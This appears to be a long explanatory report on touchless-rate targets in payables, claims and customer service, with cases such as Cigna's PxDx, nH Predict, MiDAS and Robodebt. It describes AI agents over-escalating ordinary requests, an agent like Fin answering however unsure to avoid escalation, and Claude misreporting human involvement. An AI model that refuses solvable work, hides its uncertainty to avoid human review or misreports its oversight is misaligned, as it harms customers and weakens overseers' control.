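Suppose a payables supervisor earns a $500 bonus for each point the touchless rate rises. Spending ten hours on the exceptions that hold the rate down might raise it by a point. If the supervisor spends those hours checking released invoices instead, they earn no bonus for it, even if they find $20,000 of wrong payments.

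Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer with a good, objective measure of one task may still do better to pay a flat wage, because a worker on a flat wage gains nothing by neglecting the other tasks. The case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating. In another example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more output of lower quality.

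A touchless target may be worse than the model implies. In the model, a worker who does more of one task has less effort left for another. But a manager can lower a threshold with almost no effort, and the rate rises because fewer cases get checked. One remedy in the model is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. This would help less with touchless targets, because whoever sets the threshold also determines how many errors there are for the checker to find.

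The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about pay. Electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent representatives, when some of the work is hard to measure. Franchisees face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores get no incentive pay. The claim that touchless targets reduce review is a plausible inference from this evidence, but their model doesn't show how often this happens or how many extra errors result.

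### Savings now, errors later

When a department reviews fewer cases, it saves on wages the same month, but the extra errors take longer to appear. A claimant may need months to appeal against a refusal, a supplier may dispute a short payment at the end of the quarter, and auditors may find a duplicate payment the following year. The cost often falls on the complaints, legal or audit budget, so the department that cut review may never see it.

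In the worked example of 10,000 cases a month, raising the touchless rate from 65 to 80 percent by lowering the threshold saved $7,500 a month in review costs and added $15,000 a month in error costs. Suppose every extra error is found three months after release.

| End of month | Review savings so far | Extra error costs so far | Apparent gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22,500 | $0 | $22,500 gain |
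| 4 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 gain |
| 6 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| 9 | $67,500 | $90,000 | $22,500 loss |
| 12 | $90,000 | $135,000 | $45,000 loss |

The change loses money from the first day but looks profitable for almost half a year. If management reverses it after month six, errors costing another $45,000 have yet to come to light. If only half the errors ever come to light, the visible costs match the savings from the fourth month on. The accounts then show a cumulative gain that stays at $22,500, while the firm and its customers together lose $7,500 a month.

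Extra work can go unnoticed too. *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026) describes payables departments where the touchless rate rises and the team celebrates, but exceptions also rise and the existing staff absorb them. Nobody measures the cost of the rework, and the finance chief sees efficiency even though the department has a backlog.

The slides give rough exception rates of 8 percent without automation and 12 to 18 percent with it. Scheer attributes part of the rise to better detection, since software catches mismatches that clerks used to miss. A manager under pressure to reduce exceptions could loosen the matching rules, which would raise the touchless rate but undo the improvement in detection.

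### Ways to raise the rate

A firm can raise the rate by making the software more likely to be right, but it can also do so without improving the software's accuracy, by checking less or changing how it calculates the rate.

| Change | How it raises the rate | Likely effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic invoices | The software no longer has to read scans | Fewer misread values |
| More purchase orders | Matching has a record to compare | More wrong invoices caught |
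| Cleaner supplier data | Correct invoices stop failing the match | Fewer payments to old or duplicate accounts |
| Guided claim forms | Claims arrive complete | Fewer decisions on missing facts |
| Lower threshold | Doubtful answers take effect | Usually a higher share wrong |
| Wider matching tolerance | Larger price differences pass | More overpayments |
| More automated attempts | Each case has more chances to pass | Never fewer wrong answers released, though the share can fall |
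| Batch approval | One click clears many cases | More errors pass unread |
| Redefining a "touch" | Some human work drops out of the count | None directly |
| Making a person harder to reach | Customers give up | More problems left unsolved |

A wider tolerance can make sense for small sums. If an exception costs $6 to handle, a difference of $4 isn't worth pursuing. But with a percentage tolerance, the allowed difference grows with the invoice. On a $4,000 invoice, a 1 percent tolerance lets through a difference of $40, and a 5 percent tolerance lets through $200. A supplier who learns that the limit is 5 percent can add almost that much to every bill.

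Batch approval keeps a person in the process only formally. If a supervisor selects 200 invoices and approves them together, the records show a human approval for each one, though the supervisor may have read none of them. Depending on how it defines "touchless", the firm can count these invoices towards its target or present them to an auditor as reviewed.

Redefining a touch can lead to less review even though it doesn't itself let more cases through unreviewed. A clerk who checks an invoice usually finds nothing wrong and leaves it unchanged. If those invoices count as touchless, the figures leave out most of the clerk's checks, and someone planning next year's staffing may conclude that the work isn't needed.

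The last row of the table applies only to customer service. A company can raise its containment rate by moving the phone number off the contact page or by having the chatbot ask two more questions before it offers to transfer the customer to a person.

Vendors do not always separate the two kinds of change. Hypatos advises customers to tackle the exception types that account for most of the volume, and lists tolerance adjustment alongside better purchase-order data and standard supplier formats. It claims that companies that work on data quality reach touchless rates 10 to 15 points higher than those that only buy technology, but gives no sample. *Why Claims Straight-Through Processing Breaks Down and How to Get It Right* (Deepak, 2026), an article from the claims-software vendor Infrrd, recommends guided forms and links between systems so that adjusters no longer copy data by hand.

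These improvements need the cooperation of suppliers, buyers and IT staff. If the target is due at the end of the quarter and the rate is still five points short, only a quick change, such as a lower threshold or a looser definition, will work in time.

### Cutting reviewers before the results

Cutting staff in the expectation of meeting a touchless target can make the target very hard to undo. Suppose each reviewer in the worked example handles 500 cases a month. At a touchless rate of 65 percent, people review 3,500 cases and the department needs seven reviewers. At 80 percent it needs four. Finance writes 80 percent into next year's budget, and the department lets three reviewers go in December, expecting a better version of the software in January.

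If the new version is late or no better, the 95 percent threshold still sends 3,500 cases a month to people. Four reviewers can handle 2,000, so the backlog grows by 1,500 a month. The department can let customers wait, give each case a little over half the usual time, or lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold stops the backlog growing and meets the target. If the department does that, the number of reviewers determines the threshold from then on, instead of the costs of reviews and errors.

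Restoring the earlier level of review takes much longer. The department has to hire and train reviewers, and someone has to ask for money that finance has already booked as saved. To justify the request, they need evidence that released cases are going wrong. But the department now releases 1,500 cases a month that it used to review, and those are the released cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Unless someone audits a sample, the department loses that evidence when it cuts review.

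This department is invented, and the sequence is an argument about incentives, not a record of what firms have done. Two of the sources describe parts of it in general terms. According to Scheer's slides, a leaner team can be fragile, and in some departments only a few people have the knowledge needed for difficult cases. Deepak writes that many insurers set a target for straight-through processing and put a model into production, expecting hands-off claims, but then find adjusters still doing manual work around it. An insurer that had already cut adjusters to match the target would have fewer people to do that work.

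### What vendors charge for

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service increasingly charge for results, which gives the seller a stake in the rate too. For example, the software company Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution by its agent Fin, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page. A resolution is confirmed if the customer says the answer helped, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The price is the same for both, even if the customer left because they were frustrated and gave up. For businesses that use another company's help desk, Fin has a base price of $49 a month that includes 50 resolutions, and it treats 24 hours of silence as an assumed resolution.

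Fin's terms also partly protect the buyer. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, and it charges nothing if Fin's last message was a question that the customer ignored. If a customer asks for a person, the handover is normally free. On Intercom's own help desk, however, if the business has told Fin to collect information before the handover, and the customer asks for a person but goes quiet without supplying it, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

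Suppose Fin is unsure whether a shop's policy covers a customer's refund. If it answers and the customer leaves the conversation, Intercom earns $0.99. If it passes the conversation to a person because it is unsure, Intercom earns nothing. Even an answer with a one-in-five chance of ending the conversation brings in about 20 cents on average. On that conversation alone, Intercom earns the most if the confidence threshold for escalation is zero, so that Fin answers however unsure it is, whereas the shop's best threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs it.

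The shop also gains from a higher rate, at least at first. If a reply from its own staff costs $5 and it has 10,000 conversations a month, each extra point on the resolution rate costs $99 in fees and saves $500 in wages. Sierra, which sells a rival agent, argues for this arrangement in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. It usually charges nothing for escalated cases, and argues that buyers therefore want to send it as many conversations as possible and that both sides' incentives are "aligned". Both sides do benefit when the agent finishes more conversations, but a customer who gets a wrong answer has no say in the price.

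Sellers have reasons not to tune their agents to escalate less, since a shop that keeps losing customers will eventually cancel the contract. The shop can also set its own escalation rules in Fin. Price terms show how a seller earns money, but not whether it has tuned its agent this way.

Some of the terms have moved away from rewarding only full automation. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that the company changed its billing on 12 March 2026 partly because full automation "isn't always appropriate". Until then, it charged only when no human took part. Now it also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the business has designed to end with a person, for example by gathering the details of a disputed transaction and passing them to staff for confirmation. Intercom no longer loses revenue on these planned handovers, but it still earns nothing from an unplanned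 escalation, when Fin doesn't know the answer.

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, introduced a different billing scheme on 18 May 2026. If a customer has not followed up within 72 hours, a language model checks the conversation to assess whether the AI agent solved the problem. Only conversations that pass count against the buyer's paid allowance. Conversations that merely ended without a request for more help don't count, nor do those that a human agent finished.

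| What happens | Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer goes silent after an answer | $0.99 | Charged only if a language model judges the problem solved |
| Customer asks for a person | Normally free | Free |
| Agent completes a planned handover | $0.99 | Free |

Zendesk's check should remove some of the reward for conversations in which the customer gave up. Forrester, a research firm, thinks paying for verified resolutions aligns prices with business results. But the checking model has only the text, so it may pass a conversation that ended with a tracking link that didn't load. Zendesk also runs the check itself, and its income depends on the result. Analysts at Info-Tech Research Group think the claim of verified resolutions can't be confirmed without something like Quality Score, a planned tool that would assess every conversation but is also Zendesk's.

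Under per-conversation pricing, the seller earns the same whether the agent answers or escalates, so it has no direct reward for avoiding escalation, but the buyer still saves wages when the rate goes up. Decagon offers both per-conversation and per-resolution contracts, and charges more per resolution. According to *Decagon AI Pricing* by HappyRobot, another vendor, Decagon says that most of its customers choose to pay per conversation, partly because "resolved" is hard to define.

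### When a target helps

A touchless target can help managers fund real improvements. Electronic invoicing and cleaner supplier records are dull projects with benefits spread over several departments, and a manager may find it easier to get money for them by citing a number that finance already tracks. Hypatos proposes a cautious way to set the target. A buyer starts five points below the rate it reached in a trial on its own documents, aims for the trial rate after 90 days of adjustment, and adds three to five points after a year of analysing exceptions. A buyer whose trial reached 80 percent would start at 75 and eventually aim for 83 to 85. This bases the target on results, although the results are measured in touches, not errors.

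Review also makes people wait. Deepak cites a 2025 survey by the research firm J.D. Power in which property claims completed within 10 days scored 762 out of 1,000 for satisfaction, compared with 595 when repairs took more than 31 days. Part of that gap probably exists because small losses are quicker to settle and less upsetting. Still, a manager who reviews every simple claim makes customers wait, and the cost of a review may not include that delay.

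Managers may also hold back from cutting review if errors have serious enough consequences for them. This works best if the errors come to light quickly and the same manager has to deal with them, as when an unpaid supplier phones the department that missed the payment. Scheer's benchmarks include payment accuracy, a measure of quality that managers could use alongside the touchless rate. For product companies more than a year into automation, "excellent" means a touchless rate of at least 80 percent and a payment accuracy of at least 99.5 percent. Payment accuracy covers both reviewed and untouched payments, so if 80 percent of payments go out untouched and the reviewers make no mistakes, 99.5 percent accuracy means that about 0.6 percent of the untouched payments are wrong.

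Measuring one kind of error can increase another. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory, workers may start to neglect their machines when a manager monitors quality as well as output. Similarly, an insurance manager whose targets are the touchless rate and overpayments could meet both by letting the software refuse more claims, because wrongful refusals would count against the manager only if people appealed.

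Finally, some agents escalate too much, and a target that makes them escalate less could be an improvement. tianpan.co's *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*, an engineer's blog post, argues that an agent will learn to hand over any doubtful request if its training penalises wrong answers but not escalations. The human queue fills with problems the agent could have solved. The AI team manages the share of requests kept away from people and the support team manages the queue, so nobody is responsible for the total cost. The post offers no data, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests support part of the argument, since two of their eight language models had implicit thresholds above 100 percent.

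The blog post suggests reviewing fifty recent escalations to see what the human did in each that the agent could not have done. If the answer is usually nothing, the firm has good reason to raise the rate. But this sample leaves out the conversations the agent kept, so the firm also needs to check some of those to find out how many should have gone to a person.

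## What happened when insurers and governments automated claims and benefits decisions?

Firms rarely publish what happened after they cut human review, so the fullest accounts come from lawsuits, public inquiries and leaked documents. Four cases are well documented, two involving the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth and two involving the governments of Michigan and Australia, which used software to claim back benefits. The documents made public refer to money saved, speed or staying close to a forecast. None includes a target for the touchless rate, so any link to such a target is an inference.

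### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's claims process, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Refusing a claim on medical grounds could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a doctor then reviewed it. Paying small bills without review was cheaper, so Cigna had a touchless process that approved all of them.

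More than a decade ago Cigna introduced PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. If a claim is for a test or treatment that isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks it for refusal and sends it to one of Cigna's doctors. According to former employees, the doctors sign these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign fifty. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

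None of these refusals was touchless by a strict definition, because a doctor signed every one. If the former employees are right, though, PxDx worked like batch approval of invoices. Cigna denies that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid for the test in every case without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. It also predicted "a negative customer experience", but it added the test. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled, but ProPublica did not report a quota for refusals or a bonus for making them. It is therefore an inference that Cigna pressed its doctors to refuse more claims.

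Nobody outside Cigna knows what share of the refusals was wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna upheld its refusal, and an independent reviewer overruled it seven months after the test. In May 2023 a congressional committee pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of requests for treatment, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. These figures are weak evidence about PxDx because they cover refusals made before treatment, and PxDx handles bills afterwards.

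Cigna said it built PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and that a refusal affects payment, not care, because the patient has already had the test. Alan Muney, who led the design of PxDx, claimed it had saved billions of dollars. Cigna replied that any savings went to its clients, but ProPublica noted that it gave no figures for the savings or for how much it passed on. Patients sued in a federal court in California, alleging that Cigna had broken state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review, The Hospitalist reported. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members.

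### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover for a fixed payment per member and often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve treatment in advance. Many older patients leave hospital needing post-acute care, such as a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), put the average cost of such a stay in traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. An insurer can therefore save thousands of dollars by refusing one stay.

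UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care, in 2020. The naviHealth tool nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with past patients. In a 2019 case, before the purchase, the tool forecast 16.6 days, and naviHealth ended coverage on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer.

The Senate subcommittee obtained UnitedHealthcare's refusal rates, which regulators had not seen broken down by type of care.

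| Share of requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

At these rates, UnitedHealthcare refused about 3,000 skilled nursing requests in 2019 and 34,000 in 2022. But its refusal rate for all requests, the only one it had to report, rose just from 7.3 to 7.6 percent because post-acute care was a small part of the total.

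The subcommittee also found minutes from 2021 about an "auto authorization model", which sorted requests into those the software could approve and those that had to go to staff. In tests, requests were handled faster and refused more often. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. Another tool, which pointed clinicians to relevant evidence, saved six to ten minutes per review. Committee members worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division, and tentatively approved the authorization model. The records show an interest in cheaper review, but clinicians made the extra refusals, and the minutes contain no target for refusals.

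The clearest target in this case was for length of stay. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, cites internal documents in which naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days, and says staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 17-day forecast, that margin is about four hours. If the account is right, a person still made each recommendation but had almost no room to depart from the software's forecast. The newsletter is critical of insurers, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

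The timing does not show whether nH Predict raised the refusal rate. UnitedHealthcare was moving post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, according to its committee papers, but its refusal rate for skilled nursing had already tripled between 2019 and 2020. However, UnitedHealth has argued in court that it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the tool could have contributed to the earlier rise. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff called the figures troubling whether software or human discretion had produced them.

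UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. When the subcommittee cited a naviHealth presentation that appeared to show the tool being used to choose where patients should go, the company replied that any such suggestion was a mistake. It also attributed a fourfold rise in requests for home care to business changes unrelated to refusals.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. The judge dismissed several counts but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design of the nH Predict tool, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the evaluation and pay of the staff who recommend care, but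 not the tool's source code. The court left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. In May 2026 the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for seeking a class action. naviHealth was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### Successful appeals are not an error rate

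The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time comes from the Minnesota lawsuit. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that ended in the patient's favour. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so the figure comes from an unrepresentative group.

The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, published better figures in June 2026 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, whereas the lawsuit concerns stays that the insurer cut short. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care, 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95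 percent of the refusals appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's.

The insurers refused 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients appealed about 22 of those refusals and won about 21. The share of wrong refusals would be about 17 percent if the 98 that patients didn't appeal were all correct, and 95 percent if those were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true figure is probably in between, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends in a record that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been reasonable given the records the insurer had.

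Only a sample audit can narrow that range. The Senate subcommittee describes one that the inspector general published in 2022, covering requests for all kinds of care that were refused in 2019. It found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, but it would still mean about 85,000 wrongful refusals in 2019, most of which would never have been found through appeals.

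Success on appeal also varies by type of care. Healthcare Dive reports that insurers reversed 36 percent of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. The 95 percent reversal rate for skilled nursing is hard to explain if insurers' first decisions were mostly sound.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to replace an old mainframe and detect more fraud. The software compared the earnings that claimants and employers reported and flagged any differences. It created some of those differences by spreading a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the person had no job.

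In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of what came next. MiDAS sent the person a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped using once they found work. If no reply came within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the benefit in question, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds without any employee having reviewed the case.

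After claimants sued, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and rechecked old ones. A first recheck of about 22,000 findings showed that 93 percent were wrong. The full review found errors in 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. The agency refunded about $21 million.

This is a true released-case error rate, because the agency reviewed the cases whether or not anyone had appealed. The public record of MiDAS contains no quota for fraud findings, though critics have inferred a motive from the penalties the agency collected. Michigan argued in court that claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state then settled the main class action for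 $20 million.

### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian case has the clearest savings target. In its May 2015 budget, the federal government counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years, largely by finding and recovering welfare overpayments. The scheme that followed became known as Robodebt.

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the incomes people reported with their tax records. When the two differed, staff investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency asked recipients to explain the difference online instead. If a person did not reply or could not find old payslips, the automated system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as the amount earned in each fortnight.

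Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging that income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The person seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and receives a bill even though every report was correct. The method works only for people whose income never changes, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of a year.

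Newspapers were reporting many complaints about the scheme by early 2017, but neither the ombudsman nor the tribunal stopped it. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised how the agency treated people but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held. Tribunal members set aside some averaged debts, but the agency did not appeal, and those rulings stayed unpublished. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid.

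In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful. It also calculated that the scheme had cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved. Ministers had defended Robodebt as a continuation of earlier practice, and Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister, rejected the commission's findings against him. The government refunded the money and settled a class action in 2020 for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

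Michigan and Australia both treated silence as evidence against the person, much as Fin's pricing treats it as a sign of success.

### Automatic approval and automatic denial

TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth's finance chief told journalists in July 2026 that AI does not deny care, and that the health insurers Cigna and Aetna have taken the same position. In this arrangement, software may approve a request by itself, but only a clinician can refuse one.

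If the software wrongly refuses a request, the patient has to pay, appeal or go without care, whereas if it wrongly approves one, the insurer pays for care that the rules may not cover. An insurer that automates only approvals can raise its touchless rate without adding any automatic refusals.

The two errors also cost the insurer very different amounts. If it wrongly pays 100 bills of $350 each, it loses $35,000, and nobody complains. If it instead wrongly refuses those bills, and 5 percent of the patients appeal and all of them win, it pays $1,750 plus the cost of handling five appeals. The patients are left with the other $33,250. An insurer that sets its escalation thresholds by its own costs alone will require near-certainty before software approves a large bill and very little certainty before anyone refuses one. Lawsuits and departing customers add to the cost of wrongful refusals,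 but those costs come later and are harder to predict.

According to the Senate subcommittee, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated in 2022 that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 refusals at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Many of those refusals may have been correct, so the second figure doesn't measure harm. CVS dropped a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because it judged that it would lose too much in savings.

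In 2019 CVS tested an approval model at two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. It counted each approval that CVS staff thought should have been a refusal as a mistake. The looser setting had a mistake rate of 2.1 percent and lost about $400,000 overall. The stricter one had a rate of 1.5 percent and saved $3.6 million. For post-acute care, the stricter setting's mistake rate was 5.2 percent, and CVS suggested approving only 2 percent of those requests automatically. The calculation did not count wrongful refusals. CVS says it kept trying to approve more cases automatically, and it did not use the model for admissions until 2023.

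Approval software can also affect the cases it doesn't approve. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a firm that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that the insurers' statement is technically true, but the software determines which requests enter "the denial risk pathway". She also said that doctors now review only the requests the software has held back, instead of a random sample.

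Sutter's firm is paid by the providers whose requests insurers refuse, and she gave no figures on sampling, but the mechanism she describes is plausible. A reviewer who sees only held requests knows that the software found something wrong with each one, and has no ordinary requests to compare them with. In accounts payable, a clerk who receives an exception usually tries to get the invoice paid, but a held request for care goes to someone whose job includes refusing it. Without a sample of approved requests, the insurer also cannot tell whether its software holds the right ones.

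Staff cuts can add to the pressure on those reviewers. In January 2019 CVS expected authorisation requests in its Medicare Advantage division to rise by 16 percent that year and the clinical team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have had about 28 percent more requests. The subcommittee linked the plan to automation that CVS was developing. One part of it, a system for approving requests automatically, did not go live until August 2020 and then covered only a few groups of procedures. This resembles the invented department that cut reviewers before its software improved. The subcommittee does not report how the smaller team coped.

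Automatic approval can still be good for everyone. Sutter says her firm and a national insurer now process some radiology requests without human involvement on either side, with answers within an hour and a 92 percent success rate. She did not define success, and the project has not expanded beyond radiology.

### Allianz and claims for spoiled food

Some insurers have used AI to speed up claims without letting it decide them. Allianz, a German insurer, described one such system, Project Nemo, on its website in November 2025. Launched in Australia that July, it handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven AI agents check the policy, compare the claim with weather records, look for signs of fraud, work out the payment and write a summary in under five minutes. A claims handler then decides whether to pay. Allianz says the time from claim to settlement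 fell by 80 percent.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026) reports a similar result at Allianz Partners, the group's assistance and travel insurance business, which cut processing time from days to minutes while people still made the decisions.

By a strict definition, Project Nemo's touchless rate is zero, yet customers get most of the speed of a touchless process. The task is easier than judging how long a stroke patient needs nursing care. Weather records come from neither the customer nor the insurer, so they provide an independent check on a claim, as a warehouse count does for an invoice. A wrong payment costs at most A$500. Allianz's account includes neither an error rate nor a figure for how often handlers disagree with the agents. If they almost never do, the human decision might in time become a formality, like the signatures on Cigna's refusals.

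### Limits of the evidence

These four cases are well documented because they went wrong, and the resulting lawsuits, leaks and public anger produced records. An insurer whose automated approvals work well is unlikely to face a Senate inquiry. The cases show that cutting review can cause large errors that last for years, but not how often it does so. A fair estimate would require a list of all such systems, including those that did better than the staff they replaced. Apart from Michigan's partly manual findings, the records also contain little evidence of how often the earlier human decisions were wrong.

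Three of the four systems also used simple rules rather than modern AI. PxDx is a list of accepted procedure and diagnosis pairs, Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings, and MiDAS compared two sets of earnings. Only nH Predict makes a forecast from past cases, and its accuracy is still unknown. A current language model might notice that a claimant had lost a job halfway through the year, which averaging ignores. But it would not help if the organisation treated a claimant's silence as an admission, or if nobody checked past decisions.

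## How are automation rates being applied to AI agents?

AI agents now answer customers' questions, process insurance claims and write software, and the firms that use them publish figures much like the touchless rate. Unlike the older software, an agent takes many actions on a single case, so a firm can involve a person at several points. The rate depends on which of those interventions the firm counts as touches.

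### What a touch is when an agent takes many actions

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests. For each one, it reads the message, looks up the order, opens the customer's photo, checks the returns policy, searches for earlier claims, issues the refund, emails the customer and updates the stock record. That makes eight actions per request, or 8,000 in all. One hundred of the refunds are for $100 or more.

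| Where a person steps in | Human checks | Untouched actions | Untouched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 8,000 | 0% | 0% |
| On the agent's plan for each case | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Before every refund | 1,000 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Before refunds of $100 or more | 100 | 98.75% | 90% |

If a person checks every refund, the shop can truthfully report that 87.5 percent of the agent's actions run without human involvement, even though someone has looked at every case. If a person approves each plan, the figure is 100 percent, because the agent then acts without waiting for anyone. Only the last column is comparable with the touchless rate for invoices.

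Where the check happens also affects which errors a person can catch. Someone who approves a plan to refund the customer if the photo shows a broken lamp won't notice if the agent later misreads the photo. Someone who approves the refund itself sees the amount and the agent's reason, but may not open the photo. Approving every action would give the most chances to catch a mistake, but a clerk could probably handle the requests by hand in less time.

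Small error rates add up over many actions. An agent that gets each action right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself will complete an eight-action task without error about 92 percent of the time, and a fifty-action task about 60 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. It reports that 73 percent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude made these judgements and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. The irreversible share would look larger if Anthropic had counted cases instead of actions. For example, if each case took fifty actions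 and the irreversible ones fell at random, about a third of cases would include at least one.

### Customer service

Customer-service departments avoid part of this problem by counting whole conversations. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, launched a chatbot called Hey CommBank in late 2024. By May 2026 it was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without help from an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article does not say how the bank defines a resolved conversation, so the figure may be closer to a containment rate.

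When a bank expects a chatbot to handle 90 percent of conversations, a small error in that rate has a large effect on staffing. The bank plans for people to handle 100 of every 1,000 conversations. If the true rate is 80 percent, because some customers follow up by phone, people handle 200, and the bank has half the staff it needs.

In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs in Australia because of a new AI voice bot. It then withdrew the plan and called the announcement an "error". International Business Times Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) attributes the reversal to pushback and to evidence that call volume had not fallen as the bank expected.

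Cuts continued after the reversal. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that hundreds of people who had answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs. They worked for Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg, and their jobs were separate from those the bank had kept in 2025.

The bank has cut many other jobs, but most of those cuts are weak evidence about its chatbot. In April 2026 it announced about 120 cuts, and the union described only six of them as "impacted by automation", according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. The union later put the year's total at more than 1,000, while the bank said more than 500 people had moved to other roles, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

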